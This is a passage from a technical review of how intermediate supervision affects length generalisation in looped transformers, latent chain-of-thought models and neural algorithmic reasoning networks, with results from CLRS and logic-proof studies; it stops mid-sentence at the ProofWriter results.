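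Training normally checks only the answer after the last loop. The number of loops varies at random during training, and the user sets it at test time. Chen tried the network on three tasks:

| Task | Chains in training | Loops in training | Longest chains tested | Result on longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a path between two nodes of a graph? | 1–5 edges | 5–8 | 12 edges | 100% at 8 edges, chance at 10 |
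| Is a nested logical expression true? | 1–8 levels | 4–16 | 14 levels | above 90% at 14 levels |
| How are two people in a text related? | 2–5 relations | 1–12 | 9 relations | at least 66% at 6 and 7, near chance at 9 |

All three tasks have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. In the text task, the network reads shuffled sentences about parents and children, mixed with irrelevant ones. Each step to a parent counts as +1 and each step to a child as −1, and the total determines the relation. For example, one step up and one step down total 0, which means the two people are siblings. The total is always odd if the number of steps is odd and even if it is even. Chen included wrong answers that matched the right one in this respect, so the network could not reject them by counting steps.

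Looping made the most difference on graphs. An ordinary transformer with four times as many parameters scored 77% on paths of six edges and fell to chance at eight. On the other two tasks, larger transformers without loops did as well or slightly better, so those results are less informative about looping. Accuracy on the text task was also weak within the trained range, reaching only 82% on chains of five relations.

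### Why k loops carry information along only k edges

In the graph task, every node has its own vector, and an attention mask lets each node attend only to itself and the nodes with an edge leading to it. The mask adds −∞ to the attention scores of all other nodes, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. The rest of the loop processes each node separately.

Suppose the path from s to r has four edges:

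s → v₁ → v₂ → v₃ → r

At the start, r's vector contains information only about r. In loop 1, r reads v₃, while v₃ reads v₂. In loop 2, r reads v₃ again, and v₃'s vector now contains information about v₂. Information about v₁ reaches r in loop 3, and information about s in loop 4.

The same argument works for any length. If each node's vector after t loops depends only on nodes at most t edges back, one more loop adds information from neighbours one edge back, whose vectors depend on nodes at most t edges further back. The new vector therefore depends on nodes at most t + 1 edges back, so k loops can carry information along at most k edges.

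The output layer reads the vectors of both s and r, but the limit still applies because the edges are directed and s receives nothing from the nodes that come after it. With three loops, the network cannot determine whether the four-edge path exists. Chen's results match this closely, with accuracy dropping to chance when the network ran one loop too few.

This limit also makes shortcuts easy to detect. After one loop, a network has no information about a path of 12 edges, so it should score about 50% on such questions. If it scores higher, it must be using something other than the path.

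### Demanding the answer at every loop

To compare the two kinds of final-answer supervision, Chen used a loss that moves gradually from one to the other:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(ŷ(T), y) + (α / T) · [ CE(ŷ(1), y) + … + CE(ŷ(T), y) ]

Here ŷ(t) is the network's output after loop t, y is the correct final answer, T is the number of loops, and CE is the cross-entropy, the same −log p loss as before. Only the last loop counts when α = 0, and all loops count equally when α = 1. At α = 0.1 and T = 8, the first seven loops together make up less than 9% of the weight.

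Chen widened the network's vectors from 128 to 256 for this comparison, because the narrower network could not get past eight edges with either objective. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Supervision | 10-edge paths, enough loops | 12-edge paths, one loop | Training accuracy, averaged over loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| last loop only (α = 0) | 84% | 50.0% | 87.6% |
| light per-loop loss (α = 0.1) | 50% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
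| full per-loop loss (α = 1) | 51% | 65.4% | 96.9% |

Even the light per-loop loss reduced accuracy on 10-edge paths to chance in every run. Networks trained with either per-loop loss also scored 65% to 70% after a single loop on 12-edge paths, which is impossible without a shortcut. Chen suggests that these networks estimated the answer from the density of the graph or the number of edges at the start node. Such an estimate lowers the loss at early loops, when the network cannot yet have computed the answer.

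According to Chen, these guesses take up capacity the network needs for tracing paths. The results of widening the vectors from 128 to 384 support this. With the full per-loop loss, training accuracy rose from 94.7% to 98.3%, but average accuracy on longer paths stayed at about 75%. With last-loop supervision, accuracy on longer paths rose from 75% to 87%.

A theorem in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a similar separation, assuming that a model's function can be split into a well-structured part and a shortcut part. Accuracy on familiar data then depends mainly on how well the shortcut part fits, while accuracy on unfamiliar data depends on the structured part. A network can therefore fit its training data better without extrapolating any further.

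However, the harm was limited. The 75% average covers paths of 6, 8, 10 and 12 edges, and a network would score that by solving the first two lengths and guessing on the others. So networks trained with the per-loop loss still generalised from five edges to eight. At width 128, the two objectives did equally well. No network beat chance on 12-edge paths. The 84% at ten edges is also less impressive than it looks, because a network would score the same by solving 68% of the questions and guessing the rest.

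The shortcut also depends on the data. One loop could beat chance only because something visible near the two nodes was correlated with the existence of a long path. The per-loop loss might do less damage on graphs without that correlation.

The timing of the supervision may matter more than the number of loops it covers. Chen trained the graph network with five to eight loops on paths of at most five edges, so information always had enough loops to cross the path before the last output was supervised. Because the number of loops varied, last-loop supervision trained the outputs of loops 5, 6, 7 and 8 equally often. The per-loop loss also trained the network to output answers at loops 1 to 4, before information could have crossed the longest paths.

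In the text task, by contrast, training used anywhere from 1 to 12 loops. If each number is equally likely, checking only the last loop gives the same average loss as checking all 12 loops with equal weight. Last-loop supervision therefore also trained the network to answer early on this task. This may partly explain the weak text results, though Chen did not test it. The text task is also harder because the network has to find the relevant sentences itself.

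### Where repeating the final answer helps

A small experiment by Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, is consistent with Chen's graph results. Niu's looped network answered questions that combined two facts. When training gave all four loops the same target, the cosine similarity between the outputs of the first and last loops rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and accuracy fell on both the training data and unseen combinations. Niu argues that repeating one target causes the problem, and that targets that differ from loop to loop may still help. The experiment did not test questions that combined more than two facts.

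*Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports that requiring the final answer repeatedly seems to be a main contributor to performance on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, and that it also helps on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The complete answer is a reasonable early target in Sudoku because a network can fill in the easy cells first and improve the rest later, and it runs several loops between checks. A yes-or-no question about a path is different because it has no easy part to answer first.

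*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise favours supervising every loop, in networks that restore hidden tokens. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) instead makes the early targets easier by having each step produce a copy of the answer with fewer errors than the one before. These copies are not intermediate results of a repeated rule. In all these tasks, the loops refine an answer, so the results do not conflict with Chen's on longer chains.

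### How far final answers alone can go

Kohli and colleagues provide stronger evidence for last-loop supervision. They trained looped networks on chains of up to 12 facts about invented entities. A network trained with eight loops reached chains of 19 facts when it ran more loops at test time, while one trained with six loops reached 14. Adding more loops eventually made the predictions worse, which the researchers call overthinking.

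They also trained a network with a random number of loops, from two to eight, and it too reached 19 facts. Like Chen's per-loop loss, this training requires the network to give the final answer after different numbers of loops, but it did not cause the same damage, possibly because the researchers built their facts to rule out shortcut solutions. Each loop also had four layers and no mask like Chen's, so a few loops could cover more of the chain.

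Although the loss depended only on final answers, the training data contained much information about single steps. It included every individual fact, and the main experiments introduced longer chains only after the network had mastered shorter ones. The answer to a two-fact question is also an intermediate state of a longer question that starts the same way. In one run, the network needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts but then quickly learned chains of up to 19, so most of the training went into discovering the rule.

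Looped networks can form intermediate states without labels for those states. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined two looped networks trained only on the final answers to chains of at most 11 relations. In one, the position that produces the answer contained the correct intermediate entity after every loop, even on chains of 14 relations. In the other, which follows Kohli and colleagues' design, the intermediate entities appeared at successive positions in the sequence.

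Liang and colleagues then checked whether the second network used these states. On 14-step chains, they replaced the state at step 5 with one from a chain with the same relations but a different starting entity. In 73.4% of 64 trials, the network's final answer matched the one that followed from the replacement.

The states became less reliable as chains grew, and the networks seldom corrected their own errors. On some tasks, they reached correct answers without representing every intermediate state. One of these tasks multiplies a running value by a given number and adds 1 at each step. A multiplier of zero resets the value to 1, so earlier steps don't affect the answer and a long input can contain a much shorter chain.

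### True values on arithmetic graphs

The most detailed test of true intermediate labels in a looped network comes from Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. (This is Siyu Chen, not the author of the graph study.) Their problems are networks of equations, in which each variable depends on earlier ones and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For example:

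a = 20, b = 2, c = 6

d = a + b = 22

e = b + c = 8

f = d × e = 176, which becomes 15

The looped network should work out one layer of the graph at a time. It reads a, b and c in the first loop, computes d and e in the second, and computes f in the third. The loss follows the same schedule:

loss = sum, over every loop t and every variable i with depth(i) ≤ t, of −log pₜ(value of i)

Here pₜ is the probability the network assigns after loop t. Because f has depth 3, it does not affect the loss in the first two loops. Unlike Chen's per-loop loss, this one includes a value only once the network has had enough loops to compute it.

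The researchers added two other mechanisms. The first, anchoring, converts the hidden vectors into symbols after each loop. For each variable, the network picks the most likely value, and the next loop starts from a fresh vector for that value. Small errors in the vectors therefore cannot accumulate across loops. The second mechanism trains the network to correct mistakes. The researchers randomly replaced some computed values with wrong ones, and the network had to restore the correct values in the next loop. It can do this because the original equations are still in the input.

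They trained on graphs with up to 32 variables and tested on graphs with up to 128. A graph counted as solved only if every value was right. Performance improved as they added each mechanism:

- **Final values only**: networks with and without loops failed on all but small graphs, even within the trained range.
- **Written trace**: accuracy was near perfect up to 32 variables and still good at about 40, but then fell quickly.
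- **Labels at every loop**: the looped network did better than the trace, but got steadily worse as graphs grew.
- **Labels and anchoring**: performance on large graphs improved considerably.
- **Labels, anchoring and error correction**: accuracy was near perfect at every size tested.

Labels alone were therefore not enough for reliable performance on the largest graphs. Error correction helped because a network that repairs most of its mistakes before they spread can run for much longer. Error correction required a block of four layers, as two were too few to correct old values and compute new ones in the same loop.

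The experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels, though, because the amount of computation also changed. The looped network trained only on final values always ran the same number of loops, four in the best version, while the labelled networks could run more loops on deeper graphs.

The researchers reported accuracy by number of variables, not by the length of the longest chain of dependent equations. A graph with 128 variables has four times as many values to compute as one with 32, but its longest chain need not be four times as long. Larger graphs did require more loops, so the test included some longer chains. On the same graph, the written trace took more sequential steps than the looped network, because it computed one variable at a time while the network computed a whole layer at once.

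### Labels inside a pretrained language model

Chain length is easier to measure in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026). Shapiro made the middle 12 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 24 layers, into a loop. The model read a shuffled table of who passes an object to whom, such as Ben to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, then had to find who held the object after a given number of passes. Shapiro trained it with a label for the state after each loop, so if Ben started with the object, the labels were Max, then Eve, then Kai.

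Shapiro then trained the model for another 1,000 steps on final answers alone. The intermediate states were still correct in 625 of 640 cases. When the model ran more loops than the question required, it usually continued to the next correct person (357 of 384 cases), and it stayed on the answer only once. This is good evidence that the model had learned to apply the rule once per loop. It also means someone has to stop the model after the right number of loops.

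With chains of up to 12 steps in training, accuracy on longer ones declined gradually:

| Steps | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 91.4% | 85.9% | 70.3% | 46.1% | 10.9% |

Shapiro defined the model's reach as the chain length at which accuracy falls to about 71%. For training limits of 4, 6, 8 and 12 steps, the reach was between 1.44 and 1.50 times the limit. Training on longer chains extended the reach roughly in proportion, but the model still did not learn a procedure that worked at every length.

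In a separate comparison, with up to eight steps in training, Shapiro fine-tuned the same base model to write out its steps. This model got 127 of 128 answers right at 10 steps, 13 at 11 steps and none from 12 onwards. Over lengths 11 to 14, it scored 2.5%, compared with 53.1% for the looped model.

That gap may come from a limit on output length rather than a difference in reasoning. In the speed tests, the trace model typically generated 96 tokens regardless of the number of steps, because its output had a fixed limit. Longer traces may therefore have been cut off before the answer, which would also explain the sudden drop. Shapiro suggests instead that the small model could not keep a longer trace coherent, but did not test this. The two models also had different training histories, and Shapiro did not compare them with a looped model trained only on final answers.

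### From continuous thoughts to labelled ones

A model can also reason without written steps by taking its last hidden state, instead of a token, as its next input. Hao and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Coconut, in 2024. Its "continuous thoughts" add positions to the sequence, as a written trace does, but they are vectors instead of words.

Coconut starts from a model trained on written traces and replaces the steps one by one. On the ring, with z₁ and z₂ for the continuous thoughts, the loss changes in three stages:

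Stage 0: −log p(x₁ | x₀) − log p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂)

Stage 1: −log p(x₂ | x₀, z₁) − log p(x₃ | x₀, z₁, x₂)

Stage 2: −log p(x₃ | x₀, z₁, z₂)

*MIRAGE* (2026) stresses that the loss applies only to the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts have no targets of their own. In stage 1, training encourages the model to put information about x₁ into z₁, because this helps it predict x₂. By stage 2, only the final answer remains to be predicted. The written steps guide the early stages of training, but nothing afterwards requires z₁ and z₂ to keep representing x₁ and x₂. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that Coconut uses this gradual schedule because it cannot supervise the hidden vectors directly.

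Two methods from 2025 keep some supervision on the vectors. CODI trains the model to match internal activations of a version that writes its steps out. SIM-CoT goes further and adds a small decoder that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching continuous thought. On the ring, this adds:

−log q(x₁ | z₁) − log q(x₂ | z₂)

where q is the decoder's probability. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) accordingly treats CODI as weak supervision and SIM-CoT as strong.

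*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes between training a hidden state to predict later steps and training it to preserve the step it stands for. In Coconut's first stage, the indirect signal trains z₁ to help predict x₂. SIM-CoT's labels, applied through its decoder, also train z₁ to preserve x₁.

*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) reports that SIM-CoT's step labels significantly improve the results of both Coconut and CODI. This is further evidence that true intermediate labels can help where repeated final answers may not. But all these methods fix the number of continuous thoughts before training, so better accuracy does not show that a model could use more thoughts to follow a longer chain. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 used one thought for each stage in the original Coconut experiments, up to six stages.

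### Do true labels take a network further?

Separating the two kinds of label removes the direct contradiction. Chen found that demanding the final answer too early was harmful, while Altabaa and colleagues, Shapiro and SIM-CoT supplied targets that matched the work done so far. But the results do not show that true labels produce longer chains than final answers alone:

| Study | Targets in training | Longest trained chain | Longest chain reached | Ratio |
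|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, graphs, width 256 | final answer, last loop | 5 | 10 (84% correct) | 2.0 |
| Chen, graphs, width 256 | final answer, every loop | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Kohli and colleagues | final answer, last loop | 12 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Shapiro | true state, every loop | 12 | 18 (70% correct) | 1.5 |

The ratios are not directly comparable, because the tasks, networks and standards of success differ. For example, guessing scores 50% on Chen's task but far less on the other two. Still, the ratios don't suggest that networks trained with true labels extrapolate further.

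A fair test would train one looped network in all three ways, with the same data and the same choice of loops. Chen's graph task would suit this well because it has a natural target after each loop t, namely whether r can be reached from s in at most t edges. For the four-edge path, these labels would be no, no, no, yes, whereas the per-loop loss in Chen's experiment used yes after all four loops.

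True labels may also help indirectly, by making anchoring practical. Liang and colleagues found that networks trained on final answers fail on long chains as their internal states degrade. Anchoring addresses this problem by picking the most likely symbol after each loop, but that blocks the ordinary training signal from the last loop to the earlier ones. Researchers can pass back an approximate signal, as Gray did with hard unrolling, but this is somewhat less reliable. A correct label at every loop gives each loop its own training signal, so the earlier loops don't need one from the last.

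## Classical algorithms: do labelled execution steps help on larger inputs

Looped networks learned shortcuts when trained to give the final answer to a graph question at every loop. Labels for the true intermediate states avoid that problem. Much of the evidence on these labels comes from neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that trains networks to carry out textbook algorithms such as sorting and graph search. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced the field's standard test in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. It covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and includes labels for the correct state after each step, which the researchers call hints.

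Labelled execution steps, or hints, have not consistently helped networks on larger inputs. In an early comparison, networks gave better final answers without hints on most of the algorithms tested. The clearest successes come from networks that can carry only the labelled state from one step to the next.

### What a hint contains

The benchmark represents every input as a graph. For sorting, each list element is a node, and the answer is a pointer from each element to the one before it in sorted order. Insertion sort works through the list from left to right and slots each new element into place among those it has already sorted:

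5 2 4 3 1 → 2 5 4 3 1 → 2 4 5 3 1 → 2 3 4 5 1 → 1 2 3 4 5

Each hint contains two markers, along with pointers that give the current order. After the third insertion, the pointers give the order 2 3 4 5 1. One marker is on the fourth position, which is how far the algorithm has got, and the other is on the second, where it has just inserted the 3.

The network is a graph neural network, in which nodes update their hidden states by exchanging messages. One round of messages stands for one step of the algorithm, and every round uses the same weights. After each round, small decoders predict the next hint from the hidden states. If yₜ is the true hint after step t and ŷₜ is the prediction, the loss is:

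loss = loss on the final answer + sum over steps t of loss(ŷₜ, yₜ)

The predicted hint also becomes an input to the next round. During training, the researchers replaced it with the true hint half the time, a partial form of teacher forcing. But the network also carries its hidden state from round to round, and that state can contain information that is not in any hint.

### When a larger input is a longer chain

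For each algorithm, the original benchmark trains on 1,000 examples with 16 nodes and tests on examples with 64. Sorting 16 elements takes 15 insertions and sorting 64 takes 63, so K grows about fourfold if the network inserts one element at a time.

Breadth-first search finds every node reachable from a starting node. At each step it marks all the neighbours of the nodes it has already reached, so K depends instead on the distance to the farthest node. In most of the benchmark's graphs, each pair of nodes has an edge with probability one half. In a graph of 64 nodes, the chance that two given nodes have neither an edge nor a common neighbour is 0.5 × 0.75⁶², or about one in 100 million. Almost every search therefore ends within two steps, so a high score at 64 nodes is little evidence that a model can handle longer chains. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) introduced a benchmark with sparser graphs of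 up to 1,600 nodes, which need longer searches.

Networks can also fail on larger inputs for reasons unrelated to chain length. CLRS numbers a graph's nodes with evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) trained a network that carried out depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs. It failed on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph because their numbers lay between 0 and 0.25.

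### Early comparisons, 2022 and 2023

Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress, although their best network averaged only 51% on the larger inputs. Later that year, Mahdavi and colleagues removed the hints from three kinds of network, and all three average scores rose. The first network's average went from 51.0% to 60.0%, and it did better without hints on 22 of the 30 algorithms. The second went from 52.3% to 57.0% and did better on 20, and the third went from 44.7% to 49.5% and did better on 16. The second comparison is less clean because that network also used hints to decide which nodes exchange messages.

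Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, suggested that the benefit is small because these networks receive the original problem again at every step, which helps the final answer more than predicting hints does. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, instead uses hints to identify when different inputs share a step. For example, bubble sort starts by comparing the first two elements, so it swaps them in both 2 1 3 and 2 1 5 3, but not in 2 5 1 3.

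The researchers built pairs of inputs that share their next step and trained the network to represent that step similarly in both. Let f(x, i) be the hidden vector for one possible hint value i, such as "node 2 is the parent of node 4", and let x′ be the enlarged input. With φ as a measure of similarity, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log [ exp φ(f(x, i), f(x′, i)) / sum over j ≠ i of exp φ(f(x, i), f(x′, j)) ] + α · KL

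The first term falls as matching vectors become more similar relative to non-matching ones. The KL term, with weight α, keeps the resulting probabilities consistent across different enlarged inputs. This loss replaced the usual hint loss. The enlarged inputs had at most one node more than the largest training example, so the network did not train on anything close to 64 nodes.

Hint-ReLIC raised the heapsort score from 32.1% to 95.2%. Some of that gain came from extra hints that reverse each pointer, which raised the score to 49.1% on their own.

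Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, instead improved training without hints. They let the network feed back its own unlabelled intermediate result at each step, and removed the node numbers from tasks that don't need them. For some tasks they also added a loss similar to Hint-ReLIC's. Any comparison-based sorting method takes the same steps on 5 2 4 3 1 as on 9 3 7 4 0, because the relative order is the same. The added loss trains the network to produce similar hidden vectors for corresponding elements at every step, without prescribing what those steps should be.

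The table shows their comparison on 64-node inputs, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Hints, standard | No hints, standard | Hint-ReLIC | No hints, modified | Modified, with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points | 88.9 | 82.0 | 98.5 | 94.6 | – |
| Bridges | 93.8 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 98.9 | – |
| Depth-first search | 39.7 | 33.9 | – | 34.5 | – |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 76.8 | 66.4 | – |
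| Topological sort | 87.3 | 84.3 | 96.6 | 94.6 | – |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.7 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 95.3 | – |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.0 | >99.9 | – |
| Shortest paths, acyclic graphs | 88.1 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 | – |
| Dijkstra | 93.4 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 | – |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 42.2 | – |
| Kruskal | 91.2 | 92.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Prim | 87.6 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
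| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Bubble sort | 79.9 | 81.3 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Quicksort | 70.5 | 71.6 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Minimum | 97.8 | 99.2 | 99.4 | >99.9 | >99.9 |

The modified network has the same score for all four sorting algorithms because, without hints, they are the same task.

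Standard hints did worse than no hints on 12 of the 18 algorithms, while Hint-ReLIC beat the standard network without hints on 15 of 17. How a network uses hints therefore matters at least as much as whether it has them. The modified network without hints, with the added loss where it applies, still beat Hint-ReLIC on seven algorithms, including all four sorting algorithms.

### Why imitating a sequential algorithm can hurt

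Sorting suits parallel computation. The element before x in sorted order is the largest one smaller than x, so each node could find its predecessor in a single round by comparing its value with all the others. But insertion-sort hints require the pointers to stay partly sorted until the textbook algorithm corrects them, so the loss penalises a network for finding the right order early.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared the two kinds of network round by round. Almost all the pointers reached their final values in the first few rounds in the network without hints, whereas the changes were spread over the whole run in the network with hints. The network with hints also linked its intermediate pointers poorly to its final output, as if the two were separate tasks.

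The network without hints scored about the same, between 89.7% and 91.1%, whether it was given as many rounds as insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort or heapsort would take. A parallel method may need no more sequential steps on 64 elements than on 16, so the 98.7% for sorting is good evidence of generalisation to larger inputs but not to longer chains. Depth-first search is harder to do in parallel, because each move depends on which nodes the search has already visited. The standard hints did help on that task, but they only raised the score from 33.9% to 39.7%.

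Hints do not reliably prevent a network from learning a shortcut to the answer either. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's standard network with insertion-sort hints. The loss on the final answer fell quickly, but the hint loss barely improved and hint accuracy stayed low. When they applied the final-answer decoder after every step on 64 lists of 16 elements, it produced a fully sorted list for 13 of them after step 3 and for 32 after step 4. Insertion sort itself finished none of these lists before step 14.

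So this network largely failed to learn the labelled steps while it learned the answer, rather than learning the steps and then ignoring them. The training curves cover only 1,000 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original benchmark, so longer training might have helped it learn the steps better.

### Making the state hold the label

A network cannot carry extra information between steps if its state must be one of a few labelled values. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a network on this principle. After each step, it converts the vector for every node and edge into one of a fixed set of states, and it learns from the hints which state to choose. Numbers such as edge lengths stay outside these vectors, though the network can use them to break ties between neighbours and can copy, add or increment them. Each node also takes its message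 from exactly one neighbour, so its attention does not spread out as the graph grows.

The researchers trained the network on SALSA-CLRS graphs of at most 16 nodes, with full teacher forcing. On six tasks, including depth-first search and shortest paths, it got every node of every test graph right at all sizes up to 1,600 nodes. A standard network trained with hints got 98.5% of nodes right on breadth-first search at 1,600 nodes, but it got no complete graph right. On depth-first search, it got 23.1% of nodes right.

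Because the number of states is finite, the researchers could also check every possible transition in the trained network. They confirmed that it follows the correct algorithm on graphs of any size and chains of any length, which is stronger evidence than any test score.

Both the discrete states and the hints mattered. Without the conversion to discrete states, the network did no better than the standard ones. The researchers tested training without hints only on breadth-first search, where no network reached a perfect score even on validation data. The best ones used their states to record each node's distance from the start. With k states, this worked for only about k steps, so the networks had learned a limited numbering scheme rather than a rule they could keep applying.

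Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same idea to insertion sort. Their network arranges the list as a chain in which values can move only between neighbours. Each position has one of six states, such as "left element of the current comparison", and a separate part of the network determines whether two neighbours swap values. Only the states and the values carry over to the next step.

After training on lists of 16 elements, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 elements, taking its own output at each step as the input to the next. Longer lists take more steps on average because the network makes at most one swap per step, and a random list of n elements needs an average of n(n−1)/4 neighbour swaps, which is 60 for 16 elements and 4,064 for 128. The network also predicted every intermediate state correctly, so it did not take a shortcut.

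However, the success depended on one more label. Every position needs a signal showing whether the current insertion has finished, so that it can move on to the next element at the right time. A central node collects this information, and the researchers trained it with a "continue" or "stop" label. Without that label, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16, although it still had discrete states and labels for every position and value. The researchers also supplied the result of each comparison directly. The study therefore shows that a network can learn to repeat the steps exactly when much of the algorithm is already built in.

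### Fitting every hint and still failing

Correct hint predictions are not enough if the network can carry other information alongside them. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained networks on breadth-first search, where the hint is the set of nodes reached so far. Each network passed its prediction of this set to the next step as zeros and ones, along with an unrestricted hidden state. None of the 6,000 training graphs needed more than eight steps, and 99% needed at most five.

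All 23 networks generalised to mazes that needed about 400 steps. But 6 of them failed on graphs that were both deep and densely connected, even though they had reproduced every hint on every training graph. After several correct steps, they marked distant nodes as reached long before the search could have got there. One network made no mistakes until step 16, then marked the whole graph as reached by step 17.

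The researchers traced the failure to the hidden state. When they reset it to zero every four steps and kept only the set of reached nodes, five of the six networks recovered. In a separate version that carried no hidden state between steps, all 23 networks solved both the mazes and the deep, dense graphs.

The trigger was each node's neighbour count, an input that breadth-first search does not need. Nodes in the dense graphs had more neighbours than almost any node in training, and the higher counts gradually pushed the hidden state towards "reached". Removing that input, or adding 200 dense graphs to the training data, also fixed the problem. The training hints could not prevent the error because almost every training search ended before the error would have appeared.

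Labels can also leave the state unconstrained when they serve only as an additional target. Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, trained transformers on sequences of one to four operations, such as folding a sheet of paper or shifting the rows of a grid, and tested them on five to eight. An extra output was trained to predict the true state after each operation, but the transformer did not have to use that prediction. With a position encoding that handles longer sequences well, the labels raised exact match from 65.1% to 66.7% on folding and from 57.5% to 59.8% on grid shifts. Without that encoding, the same transformers scored 2.1% and 9.3%, so changing the encoding helped far more than adding labels. In a test of three network sizes, the benefit of the labels grew to 8.2 points in the largest, so labels may matter more at larger scales.

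### Current results, with and without hints

Recent work on CLRS also suggests that hints help more when the network retains them. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added a loss that requires the network to recover the current hint from its encoded form. The loss and a more capable encoder together raised the average score on the 30 algorithms from 83.6% to 87.1%. Hiding parts of the hint during training, so that the network had to infer them from the rest, raised it to 88.4%.

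The best current results do not use hints. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, reports an average of 97.0% with a separate network for each task and 97.2% with one network for all 30. The previous best network, FloydNet, averaged 96.6% with hints for 10 of its 30 scores and about 94.8% without hints, so hints added roughly two points.

Mohsenvand's network keeps a hidden state for every pair of nodes and updates it by looking for a third node that links them. Its strictest version counts the nodes that meet certain learned conditions and passes on only whether one count is larger than or equal to another. On every loop, it rebuilds its state from the original input and these yes-or-no results, so small numerical errors can't build up. Using this version on the 12 tasks that depend only on comparisons between numbers raised the overall average to 98.0%, although Mohsenvand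 made some of the choices between versions after seeing results.

This version also carried out depth-first search perfectly on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes, after training only on final answers for graphs of at most 16 nodes. Larger graphs need more loops, so it succeeded on longer chains than it had trained on, without step labels.

Discrete states do not guarantee such a result. Mohsenvand notes that Mahdavi and colleagues gained nothing by rounding their network's hidden state to discrete codes, and that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network, trained without hints, got only 79% of nodes right in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs. The difference probably lies in the pairwise comparisons built into Mohsenvand's design, which make a repeatable rule easier to find. A network with an exact state still has to learn which states to use. Hints can teach this if the network's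 state has to hold what they specify, and a design that closely fits the problem can sometimes make hints unnecessary.

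## Logic proofs: written traces against direct answers on longer problems

Labelled steps helped networks handle larger inputs mainly when each step had to start from the labelled state. Written proofs partly meet this condition, because a language model reads its earlier lines before adding the next. Logic problems also have a natural chain length K, the number of inferences that must follow one another in the shortest proof. Since 2020, researchers have trained models on short proofs and tested them on longer ones. Written traces help with some kinds of problem, but direct answers do better on others, including those with the longest proofs.

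### Early tests on deeper proofs

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, gave a transformer facts and rules in simple English and asked whether a statement was true. For example, if Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, then Bob is green, with K = 2. Their model, RuleTaker, output only "true" or "false". Its accuracy on deeper questions depended heavily on the deepest questions in training:

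| Deepest training questions | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| K = 2 | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| K = 3 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

Many of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. The correct answer to most of the deep questions was "true", and the models trained on shallow questions probably answered "false" whenever they could not derive a statement.

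A model can give the right answer without following the proof, so the bottom row may overstate how well training on final answers alone extrapolates. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that a true statement depended on, the model changed its answer to "false" only 81% of the time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed that high accuracy can be misleading. They proved that BERT, a 12-layer transformer, could solve every problem of up to ten steps with the right weights. They then trained it on problems of up to six steps, generated in one of two ways. A model trained on problems generated one way scored 95.5% on new six-step problems of the same kind but 57.3% on the other kind, although the rules of logic were the same. The model had learned statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a problem. More rules make any statement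 easier to prove, so problems with over 40 rules usually had the answer "true". The tests used chains no longer than those in training, but the same clues could also help a model on longer chains.

Asking for a proof makes such clues less useful. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version wrote the whole proof at once. The other made a single inference, added the result to the list of facts, and repeated this until nothing new followed. After training on questions with K up to 3, they produced these shares of correct proofs:

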